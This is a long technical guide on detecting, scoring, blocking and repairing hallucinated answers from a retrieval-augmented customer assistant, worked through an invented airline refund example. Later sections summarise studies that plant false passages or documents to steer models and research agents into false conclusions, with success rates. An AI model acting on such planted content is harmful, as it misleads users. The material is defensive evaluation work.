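Artificial errors are much easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, their own collection of natural errors. When they plotted the answers by similarity, HaluEval's wrong answers were separate from the correct ones, while natural errors were mixed in with correct answers. The detector may have learned to recognize deliberately wrong answers, which is of little use when a model misreads a refund page. They didn't test the HaluEval detector on natural errors,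 so it is unknown how much its score would drop. If a vendor reports a near-perfect score, a buyer should ask whether the errors in the test were artificial or natural.

### Checks from cloud providers

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a service that gives each reply a grounding score and a relevance score. In its example, the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan, and a user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" should get a low grounding score because it contradicts the source. "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but should get a low relevance score because it doesn't answer the question. The developer sets a minimum for each score, and the service can block any reply that falls below either minimum.

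The service has two versions. The default, Classic, does not support conversational use, so an airline that switched on the check for its chatbot without choosing a version would be using it for an unsupported purpose. Classic also lowers the grounding score for reasonable inferences and covers only English, French and Spanish. The Standard version handles conversation, reasoning and more languages but is available only in some regions. Both versions accept up to 100,000 characters of source text and 5,000 of reply.

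Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a check that takes under half a second and treats each sentence as one claim. A sentence counts as grounded only if the source supports all of it. The two-sentence answer "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" scores 0.54, because the source supports the first sentence but only half of the second. The overall score roughly follows the share of supported sentences, so a ten-sentence reply with one false sentence could score about 0.9. Developers can turn on separate scores for each claim to catch such a sentence.

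Google's check takes the reply and the source text but not the customer's question. Suppose the assistant retrieves the page for saver tickets and tells a customer with a standard ticket, "You have 14 days." The page supports that sentence, so the check could pass it. The developer would need to make the assistant name the fare in its reply and compare that fare with the booking.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service for checking summaries and answers to questions, optimised for English. A fast mode returns only a verdict, and a slower one also gives the reasons for it. An optional correction feature, still in preview, rewrites unsupported text. In one example, a user asks for the current interest rate, the assistant answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected reply is "The interest rate is 4.5%." This matches the source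 but omits the date, which the user would need to judge whether the figure is still current.

None of these three guides gives a recall or a false positive rate, so a buyer has to measure both on its own answers.

### Measuring agreement between repeated answers

When asked the same question repeatedly, a model tends to give the same answer if it has learned the fact and different answers if it is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, uses this pattern. It samples several outputs and flags sentences that the others contradict, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026).

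Comparing repeated answers word for word would count "30 days" and "thirty days" as a disagreement. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, a method for detecting hallucinations, in a 2024 *Nature* article. It groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary, and it needs no answer key. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes the method's target as "arbitrary and incorrect generations", meaning wrong answers that could easily have come out differently.

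*HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation. The software samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then works out each group's share of the answers, *p*, multiplies *p* by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose the airline's assistant answers a question about a pet's ticket ten times. Five answers give 30 days, three give 14 days and two say that no refund is possible. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they contribute about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, for a total of 1.03. The table compares this with three other invented cases:

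| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit, with the current page | "30 days" ten times | 0 |
| Refund limit for a pet's ticket | Five, three and two that agree | 1.03 |
| A stranger's birthday | Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| Refund limit, with an outdated page | "60 days" ten times | 0 |

The entropy score describes the question as a whole, so if seven samples give 30 days and three give 45, it is 0.61 whichever answer the customer receives. For longer replies, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) has a version that scores single claims. It takes 25 samples and groups them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The entropy is low whenever nearly all the samples fall in one group, even if they contradict the claim. If 24 samples contradict a claim and one supports it, the entropy is only 0.17 out of a possible 1.10. A developer should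 therefore also check how many samples contradict the claim, as SelfCheckGPT does.

Sampling is expensive. Rathmayr and colleagues put the cost of semantic entropy at five to ten times that of generating a single answer.

### Wrong answers that don't vary

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples have the same meaning, even if they are all wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on seven datasets, usually with ten samples per question. Among questions with hallucinated answers, the share whose samples were all grouped as having the same meaning ranged from 39% for ambiguous general-knowledge questions to 99% for summaries of financial texts.

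For GPT-5.4, the standard method was no better than guessing on four of the seven datasets. It ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one 48–51% of the time on those four, and about 62% of the time on the other three.

The 99% figure probably overstates how consistent the models were. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of text similarity, which can rate two long summaries as almost identical even if they differ in one figure. On the same financial summaries, a method that used the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 75% for GPT-5.4, compared with 49% for standard semantic entropy. So some answers in the same group must have differed in ways that helped reveal the errors. An airline that samples refund amounts should compare the numbers exactly.

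The probabilities a model gives to each word can help when the sampled answers agree. A score that Pawar and colleagues built from these probabilities beat standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets for GPT-5.4, reaching 81% on handwritten cheques. But the score misses some confident errors. Among questions where the model hallucinated and its sampled answers all fell into one group, 21–56% had a lower uncertainty score than the typical correct case, depending on the dataset. The datasets had 200 questions or fewer, and no method was best on all of them.

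In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded questions to separate confident errors that a model corrects under some wording from those it never corrects. They call the second group "confabulations", although Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 existing methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the methods performed worst on errors that no rewording corrected.

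The detection methods also flagged hesitant replies, such as "I am not sure but maybe...", more readily than confident errors. A test that counts hesitant replies as hallucinations will therefore overstate how well a detector finds confident errors, which customers are more likely to act on.

Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings were enough to sort most errors reliably. A developer could also reword the prompt when drawing repeated samples, since an answer that depends on the wording may change. Rewording won't expose a false claim that the model makes under every wording, or an outdated page that the search returns each time.

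Agreement checks can also flag too many correct answers. On RAGTruth's questions, Chen and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model caught 94% of hallucinated answers, but only 21% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Those figures imply that it flagged about 80% of all answers. This is probably because two correct answers to an open question often include different details, which can look like disagreement.

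### How the checker goes wrong

A groundedness check can miss context even when it finds a relevant passage. If one paragraph allows refunds within 30 days and a later one excludes sale tickets, the first paragraph alone seems to support the answer "You can request a refund within 30 days" for every customer. The check needs both paragraphs and the customer's ticket type.

Claims are harder to check against long documents. On TRIVIA+, the Claude judge's F1 fell from 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, and the fine-tuned detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Length limits can also make a check fail without warning. In March 2025, a user reported in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* (J C, 2025) that a preview version of Microsoft's check flagged a text of 750 characters but not one of 751. It gave no error message until the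 text passed the documented limit of 7,500. This is only one report, and Microsoft may have fixed the problem since, but it is easy to test any service for this problem by adding harmless text to an answer that it should flag.

A simple program can check numbers by searching the source for every figure in the answer. This catches "45 days" if the page contains no 45. It misses an incorrect "14 days" if the page lists both fares and that figure belongs to the other one. It also wrongly flags a €370 refund that the assistant correctly calculated from a €420 fare and a €50 fee. The airline is better off recalculating such amounts with a fixed rule.

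Some correct answers need two passages. One page might say that saver tickets follow the group-fare rules, and another that group fares allow 14 days. Neither page alone supports "Saver tickets allow 14 days", so a check that compares each claim only with its best-matching passage will flag this correct answer. AWS evaluates all the supplied sources together, which should help. Google Cloud recommends dividing long sources into smaller pieces for better results, but a developer who does this should keep each rule in the same piece as its exceptions.

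A checker without documents must also have learned the relevant facts. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter detector on about 90,000 examples, most of them with errors inserted by GPT-4o. The detector separated hallucinated from correct text with 89% accuracy overall, but its F1 was only 0.36 for wrongly recalled facts and 0.27 for facts combined or interpreted wrongly. It often labelled these errors as correct, which the researchers attribute mainly to missing background knowledge.

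A judge may also have learned the same false claims as the generator. If both models learned from old web pages that airlines refund pet tickets, the judge may accept that claim even though the retrieved page doesn't mention pets. Agreement between models can therefore be misleading. Chen and colleagues found that a judge given a few worked examples scored an F1 of 0.93 against labels from an AI model, but 0.69 against human labels.

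Choosing a judge from another company may reduce shared errors, but judges can disagree widely. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, three judges from different model families checked the same 916 answers after a repair step and flagged unsupported content in 65%, 71% and 98% of them.

One defence is to make the judge copy out the sentence that supports each claim, and have ordinary software confirm that the sentence is on the page. This stops the judge from relying on a passage that doesn't exist. The judge can still misread a real passage, or support "60 days" with a genuine quotation from an outdated page.

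## Setting the blocking threshold and handling flagged answers

Most checks give each answer a score, and the airline has to choose the score at which its software blocks an answer. A stricter threshold blocks more wrong answers but also more correct ones. The airline also has to decide what the customer sees in place of a blocked answer.

### One check at three thresholds

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers a month and 400 of them are wrong. A check with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 320 of the wrong answers and 480 of the 9,600 correct ones, so 60% of its flags are mistaken. If the airline blocks every flagged answer, it releases 9,200 answers, of which 80 (0.87%) are wrong. The table compares this with a looser and a stricter threshold, using invented rates:

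| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Wrong answers blocked | Correct answers blocked | Mistaken flags | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | | | 0 | 0 | | 400 of 10,000 (4%) |
| Loose | 50% | 1% | 200 | 96 | 32% | 200 of 9,704 (2.1%) |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 320 | 480 | 60% | 80 of 9,200 (0.87%) |
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 380 | 1,920 | 83% | 20 of 7,700 (0.26%) |

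Going from loose to medium blocks about three more correct answers for each extra error it stops. Going from medium to strict blocks 24.

The airline should redo this calculation when it switches to a better model. If only 100 of the 10,000 answers were wrong, the medium threshold would flag 80 wrong answers and 495 correct ones, so 86% of its flags would be mistaken.

Real checks show the same diminishing returns. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tried several minimum support scores on the same claims. Raising the minimum from 0.10 to 0.90 caught 146 more unsupported claims, increasing recall from 79% to 91%, but also wrongly flagged 1,119 more supported ones.

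An assistant that both answers questions and writes summaries probably needs a separate threshold for each. At a minimum of 0.50, the check in that study flagged about 50% of the claims in answers to questions but only 34% of those in summaries, partly because its confidence was lower for the answers.

### When an answer is worth releasing

The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues give a correct answer a score of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, where *L* is the cost of an error. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, releasing it scores on average:

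*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). With *L* = 3, the airline should release an answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be correct. An answer with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The cut-off is 50% when *L* is 1 and 90% when *L* is 9. With no penalty for errors, the cut-off is zero and the assistant should always guess.

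The airline might estimate that a correct answer saves €4 of staff time and a wrong one costs €12 in refunds and complaints, which gives an *L* of 3. The harm from a wrong answer varies by question. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. The airline could use a low *L* for questions about lounge opening hours and a high one for questions about refunds.

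The same scoring can rank the thresholds in the table. With *L* = 3, the loose and medium thresholds score nearly the same over the month, at 8,904 (9,504 correct answers minus 3 × 200) and 8,880. With *L* = 9, medium scores 8,400 and loose 7,704. The strict threshold is best only if an error does more than 24 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. In general, the airline should keep tightening the threshold until the next step would block more than *L* correct answers for each extra error it stops.

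### Calibrating the score

The 75% rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning answers with a score of 0.75 are correct about 75% of the time. If only 60% of them are correct, each one the airline releases scores −0.6 on average when *L* is 3.

Groundedness scores usually need calibrating before they can be read as probabilities. In the repair study, for example, the support score is the model's probability of writing "Yes" instead of "No", which is not calibrated, according to the paper. Even a calibrated score gives only the chance that the page supports the answer, and the page may be wrong.

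To calibrate a score, the airline can have staff mark a sample of past answers as right or wrong, then work out what share were right at each score. Software can fit a curve to the results. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured how many marked answers this takes. Moon asked OLMo 3 7B whether its own answers to trivia questions were correct, and used its probability of saying so as the score. With *L* = 3 and a 75% threshold, the average result per question was:

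| Marked answers used for calibration | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.887 |
| 100 | −0.042 |
| 200 | +0.023 |
| 2,540 | +0.036 |

Always abstaining would have scored 0, so the uncalibrated threshold was far worse than having no assistant. About 200 marked answers gave most of the benefit.

Those answers have to resemble the ones the assistant will give. Moon calibrated 12 versions of small open models on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another. At the 75% threshold, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had always abstained. When the two sets were swapped, the models abstained too often but did not score worse than if they had always abstained.

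A better score can also help, though it has the same weakness. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers, using 8,000 answers already marked right or wrong. Using the copy's score instead of the original model's calibrated score raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a different set of questions, the copy's score still beat the original's but did worse than always abstaining. The airline should calibrate on its own customers' questions and recalibrate whenever it changes the model.

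### Withholding answers when two attempts disagree

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check on four models that were leading at the start of 2026. Each model answered each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the software released the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The error rates below follow from their published scores for *L* = 0 and *L* = 1.

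| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one-third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained on about a third of the questions. It stopped roughly two to four wrong answers for each correct one it withheld, which is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does no more harm than a correct answer does good. But the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a buyer who compared products on accuracy alone would choose the versions without it.

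Many errors remained, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. About 29% of Grok 4's released answers and 37% of Claude Opus 4.5's were wrong. With *L* = 3, a company would have done better to withhold all of these answers. The questions are deliberately obscure, so an assistant given the right page should do much better.

Kalai and colleagues also tried telling the models what an error would cost. They added a line to each question saying how much credit an abstention would earn, which has the same effect on the best strategy as a penalty for errors. These are the average scores with *L* = 1:

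| Model | Neither | Stated penalty | Two-attempt check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models and takes almost no effort to try. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered too often. With *L* at 3 or 9 and no check, all four scored below zero.

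Small models may ignore the stated threshold. Moon found that telling models to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also barely responded to the threshold.

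Applying the threshold in software is safer. Moon did this with a score calibrated on the same set of questions. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the share of questions answered was 46%, 17% and 4%, and the accuracy of those answers was 71%, 82% and 89%.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

Blocking a whole reply because of one bad claim wastes the rest of it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in August 2026, compared three ways to fix only the flagged claims. It used 916 answers that a detector had flagged. These contained 7,926 claims, and a second check marked 3,014 of them as unsupported.

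The first method deleted those claims. The second tried to replace each with the closest matching text from the source, and deleted it if the replacement failed a further check. The third asked a small model to rewrite the claim, and fell back on source text and then deletion. Two AI judges then looked for unsupported content in the results:

| Action | Claims kept | Answers flagged by the Qwen judge | Answers flagged by the Llama judge |
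|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Delete | 62% | 54% | 65% |
| Replace with source text | 72% | 62% | 69% |
| Rewrite | 79% | 65% | 71% |

Deletion left the fewest unsupported statements and the shortest answers. A third judge ranked the methods in the same order but flagged at least 94% of the answers for every method, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Even with rewriting, the software deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims, because many rewrites and replacements failed the final check.

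A replacement can be supported by the source and still be useless. One answer described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual, which the source didn't support. The software replaced that description with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". Rewriting worked better in an answer about computer settings, where it corrected the name of the section the user should scroll to.

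The repair software also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers, out of 916, in which human annotators had found no unsupported content. Any method can get a better groundedness score by deleting more, and nobody measured whether customers would find the repaired answers complete or helpful, so the study can't show which method is best.

Deleting a flagged sentence can make a true answer misleading. Suppose a reply says, "You can request a refund within 30 days. Sale tickets are not refundable." If the check wrongly flags the second sentence and the software deletes it, the remaining sentence is grounded, but a customer with a sale ticket will think a refund is possible. If the flagged claim is a refund period, the airline can replace the model's figure with the one in its fare table. It can delete claims that nothing else depends on, such as a remark about how popular a route is. If the flagged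 claim is the answer to the customer's question, it is better to abstain or try again.

### Retrying and abstaining

Retrying after a blocked answer may produce a correct one, but each retry also adds a chance that the check will miss a wrong answer. Suppose a check misses 20% of wrong answers, and the model gets a question wrong every time but in a different way. With one attempt, a wrong answer has a 20% chance of reaching the customer. If the software allows up to three attempts and releases the first answer that passes, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

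The airline can limit this by allowing only one retry and changing something before it, such as by searching the pages again with the customer's fare included. It should also grade a sample of the retried answers by hand, because passing the same check that prompted the retry is weak evidence that the new answer is true.

If the retry fails, the assistant should abstain. Staff can write the abstention message in advance, such as "I can't confirm the refund period for this ticket", and include a link to the fare rules and a way to reach a person. If the model writes its own message, it may add another unsupported claim.

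### Passing flagged answers to people

A person who can look up the booking may give the customer the right answer, which is worth more than an abstention, so the option of handing off to a person changes the release rule. *UtilityBench* (2026) points to research on "learning to defer", in which the decision to hand a case to an expert also depends on how well the expert will handle it.

Let *v* be the average value of sending an answer to a person, on the same scale as before. The assistant should release its own answer only if *p* is greater than (*L* + *v*) ÷ (1 + *L*). Suppose *L* is 3 and staff are right 95% of the time, so their answers score 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 on average. If their time costs the equivalent of 0.40, *v* is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, and the cut-off rises from 75% to 85%. When the queue is long and customers give up waiting, *v* falls and the cut-off should fall too.

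Reviewers who only read the answer and the page may be much less accurate than 95%. Chen and colleagues' trained annotators, working alone, were right about 77% of the time when they looked for unsupported content. If the airline's reviewers had the same accuracy on both correct and wrong answers, they would approve about 74 of the 320 wrong answers flagged at the medium threshold and reject about 110 of the 480 correct ones. Adding the 80 errors the check missed, about 154 wrong answers would reach customers, almost twice as many as if the airline blocked every flagged answer. But about 370 more customers would get a correct answer.

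Those annotators were labelling a dataset. Staff with customers waiting may do worse, especially if most flags are false and they get used to approving flagged answers. The airline can measure this by adding known wrong answers to the queue and counting how many the staff reject.

It also helps to ask reviewers a narrow question. Commey notes that people often agree more when they choose the better of two responses than when they score a single one. A reviewer could see the flagged claim beside the relevant passage and the customer's fare, and decide only whether they match. Two people could review important answers independently.

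Cost limits how many flagged answers the airline can have people review. At Commey's rough estimate of at least $1 per answer, reviewing the flags would cost at least $800 a month at the medium threshold and $2,300 at the strict one. Commey also estimates that people take days to evaluate 1,000 answers, while a model judge takes hours, so the airline may need to promise live-chat customers a later reply.

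### Combining checks

If the airline uses two checks that each miss 20% of wrong answers, the share that gets past both depends on how many of the first check's misses the second one catches. If their misses are independent, the second check catches 80% of them, and the pair misses 4% of wrong answers (20% of 20%). If it catches only half, the pair misses 10%. If both checks miss exactly the same answers, the second adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%.

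The airline also has to decide how many flags it takes to block an answer. Here are the results for the 10,000 answers if each check has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Wrong answers released | Correct answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 80 | 480 |
| Block if either check flags the answer | 16 | 936 |
| Block only if both flag it | 144 | 24 |

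Model judges are often far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one statement supported, contradicted or left open another, which is much like a groundedness check. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Kohli used a standard formula to convert this into a number of independent votes:

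9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On another dataset, it was 6.5 percentage points worse than the best model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. People disagree on many of the items, so some of these errors may be defensible readings, but unanimous agreement is still much weaker evidence than it appears.

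Choosing models from different companies somewhat reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were individually more accurate. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. These overlaps could still be larger than chance would produce, depending on how often each model was wrong.

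Checks that use different evidence are more likely to catch different errors. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) checked both the final answer of a mathematical solution and whether the reasoning justified it. Together, the two checks agreed more closely with a strong AI judge than either did alone. In a set of payment decisions described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

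If the airline already has one groundedness judge, adding a fare-table rule would probably help more than adding a second judge. To measure the overlap between checks, the airline can run them all on a few hundred of its assistant's real errors and count those that every check misses.

### Delay and streamed answers

Every check makes the customer wait, unless it runs while the model is still writing. Fixed rules take almost no time, Google Cloud's groundedness check takes under half a second, and AWS's logic check takes 5–15 seconds. Checks that run at the same time take as long as the slowest one. Running them in sequence adds their delays together, but lets the software skip the slow checks once a fast one has blocked the answer. Most assistants should run the fixed rules on every answer and save the slow checks for subjects where mistakes cost money, such as refunds.

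Chatbots often stream a reply, which means showing each word as the model writes it. The customer may then read "You have 45 days" before any check has finished. Suppose a three-sentence reply takes six seconds to write and a check takes half a second. The airline has three options:

- **Hold the whole reply.** The customer sees nothing for 6.5 seconds, but the check can read everything first.
- **Release one sentence at a time.** The first sentence appears after about 2.5 seconds. The check can't yet see a later sentence that corrects or limits it, and the software can't take back a sentence it has already shown.
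- **Stream at once and withdraw the reply if it fails.** There is no added delay, but the customer may already have read the wrong answer, acted on it or saved a screenshot, as Moffatt did with Air Canada's.

The airline should hold the whole reply to a question about refund rules until it has been checked, and show a message such as "Checking the fare rules" in the meantime. It can stream low-risk replies, such as directions to a lounge. If the software checks a reply by comparing repeated answers, it also has to hold the reply until all the answers are complete, though it can generate them at the same time.

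The software also needs a rule for when a check crashes or takes too long. If it releases the answer anyway, unchecked answers reach users without anyone noticing, perhaps during the busiest hours. For questions about refunds, the software should abstain and record the failure.

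## Finding and handling errors in the source documents

If the airline's assistant copies "60 days" from the outdated refund page, a groundedness check will pass the answer because it only tests whether the page supports the answer. To catch the error, the airline needs evidence about the refund rule from another source.

### Four errors and three guardrails

The table shows how three guardrails treat the assistant's four wrong answers to a customer whose standard ticket has a 30-day refund period. The software looks up the customer's fare in the policy table, which lists the current refund period for each fare.

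| Wrong answer | Range of 0 to 90 days | Groundedness check | Policy table |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60 days", from an outdated page | Passes | Passes | Blocks |
| "45 days", although the page gives 30 | Passes | Should block | Blocks |
| "14 days", from the page for another fare | Passes | Usually passes | Blocks |
| An invented rule about pet tickets | Passes, as there is no number to test | Should block | Passes, as there is no entry to compare |

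Only the policy table stops the 60-day answer, and only if the table is correct. If staff filled it in from the outdated page, it passes "60 days" and blocks the correct answer, "30 days". The damage is greater if the software replaces any figure that doesn't match the table, because it then changes correct answers into wrong ones. A groundedness check that uses the old page would also pass the wrong figure.

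### The error rate with copied errors

The earlier calculation for 10,000 answers at the medium threshold (80% recall and a 5% false positive rate) assumed that the check caught every kind of error equally well. Suppose instead that the assistant copied 100 of the month's 400 wrong answers from bad pages, and the check passes all 100.

| | Check can catch any error | Check passes 100 copied errors |
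|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers blocked | 320 | 240 |
| Correct answers blocked | 480 | 480 |
| Answers released | 9,200 | 9,280 |
| Wrong answers released | 80 | 160 |
| Errors among released answers | 0.87% | 1.72% |

The check's real recall is now 60%. A vendor that tested it only on unsupported answers would still report 80%.

A stricter threshold doesn't help much. With 95% recall on the other 300 errors and a 20% false positive rate, the airline would release 115 wrong answers out of 7,795, or 1.48%. It would block 1,440 more correct answers to stop 45 more wrong ones. Even a check that caught every unsupported answer and never blocked a correct one would leave an error rate of 1.03%.

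Fixing the source can reduce errors much more. If all 100 errors came from one old page, and the assistant answered those questions correctly after the page was removed, 60 of the 9,275 answers released at the medium threshold would be wrong, or 0.65%.

### Models that give up a correct answer

A model could prevent some of these errors by relying on what it learned in training when a document is wrong. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to do this. They asked 15 systems factual questions without documents and noted which questions each system answered correctly. They then supplied text with one statement changed to support a wrong answer. For example, one model that had correctly answered "Tomb Raider" received a passage edited to support "Uncharted".

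One of the researchers' two instructions let the model override the documents with its own knowledge, and the other told it to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The table shows how often systems switched from a correct answer to the planted one on a set of trivia questions. Each range covers the group's averages with the answer at three different positions in the text.

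| Systems | Own knowledge allowed | Documents first |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models reached through an API, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0–12.7% | 20.2–25.3% |
| Four small open models | 22.5–28.1% | 34.1–42.5% |
| Four models trained to use search | 35.7–40.1% | 44.2–52.2% |

Developers often tell an assistant to answer only from the documents, to discourage it from inventing rules such as the one about pet tickets. These results suggest that the same instruction makes the assistant more likely to repeat false information from a page.

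Models do worse when the whole passage supports the false answer. For *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote true and false news passages for 3,629 questions about dated events. They told the models that a passage might be incorrect, and to give the answer they believed if it conflicted with their own knowledge. Five models still gave the false passage's answer 34–82% of the time for events before their training data ended.

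That range includes questions the models couldn't have answered anyway. But GPT-5.1 answered 78% of the questions correctly with no passage, and when given a false passage, it gave the planted answer to 43%, so it must have replaced a correct answer with the planted one on at least a fifth of all the questions. The rates are probably higher than in *RAG-Stress* partly because the models are older.

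Small models seem to have very little resistance to misleading passages. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports the starkest case, based on 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading a misleading passage. The planted falsehood appeared in 59.6% of the answers, another wrong answer in 36.2%, and the right answer in 4.3%. With a correct passage, the same models got 53–73% of these questions right.

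### Asking the model to check the passage

Telling a model to verify a document before using it can make false answers more likely. Lai and Huang tested a prompt that asked the model to check whether the passage was trustworthy, relevant, consistent and sufficient, and then to answer from it or abstain. With this prompt, all five models gave the false answer more often on the older events. The rate rose from 34% to 87% for o4-mini and from 43% to 75% for GPT-5.1.

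A well-written false passage is relevant, consistent and sufficient, so it can pass this kind of check. The verification prompt also made models reject true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92% to 63%, almost entirely because it abstained more. With the same prompt, o4-mini was asked which caucus two members of the US Congress, Greene and Gosar, had tried to form in 2021. It accepted a false passage about a "Freedom First Caucus", but abstained when the passage gave the correct name, the America First Caucus.

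The main problem seems to be the instruction to answer from the passage. On 902 recent events, telling o4-mini to prioritize the passage, without any checking, raised its rate of false answers from 82% to 97%. With the verification prompt, the rate was 96%.

Lai and Huang had more success with a prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first. On the older events, this restored 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers lost with the verification prompt, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point. But the prompt works only if the model has learned the fact. On the recent events, o4-mini still gave the false answer 75% of the time.

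### Facts that the model can't know

Models are often right to rely on the document. On questions about events after their training data ended, the models in *FutureBench* answered only 1–10% correctly without a passage and 72–87% correctly with a true one. But they also accepted 72–94% of the false answers, since they had little other information to rely on.

The airline's refund rule is more like a recent event than a trivia question, because the model may have learned last year's rule or another airline's. The assistant should therefore rely on the airline's current pages over what the model learned, and the airline should focus on keeping those pages correct. Letting the model's knowledge override a document makes more sense in a tool that answers questions about settled history or science.

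Language models can answer questions about a company incorrectly even when the right document is among the files they're given. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 568 invented business facts, such as how much a grocery chain had reduced its food waste. Without documents, the models got every question wrong. When given one correct document mixed with outdated, false and irrelevant ones, three open models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters answered 11–18% of questions correctly with five documents and 7–11% with ten.

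Their remedy gave more weight to documents that the model rated as sufficient to answer the question and that led it to a confident reply. This raised accuracy to 17–21% with five documents and 12–13% with ten. The gain is modest, probably because an outdated report can also contain a complete, clear answer.

The researchers didn't give the models the documents' recorded dates, although some documents mentioned dates in their text. Every correct document was at most three months old and every outdated one was at least six months old, so an age cutoff would have removed all the outdated ones. Larger models would probably do better on this test, but an airline that could supply the dates shouldn't rely on any model to infer which page is current.

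### How many false documents it takes

A single false document is often enough to lead an AI system to a false conclusion. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They chose a false conclusion for each of 100 tasks and planted documents supporting it among the material the agents could find. The agents never reached the false conclusion without a planted document. Averaged across six combinations of software and model, they reached it in 54.7% of reports with one planted document and 58–61% with two to five.

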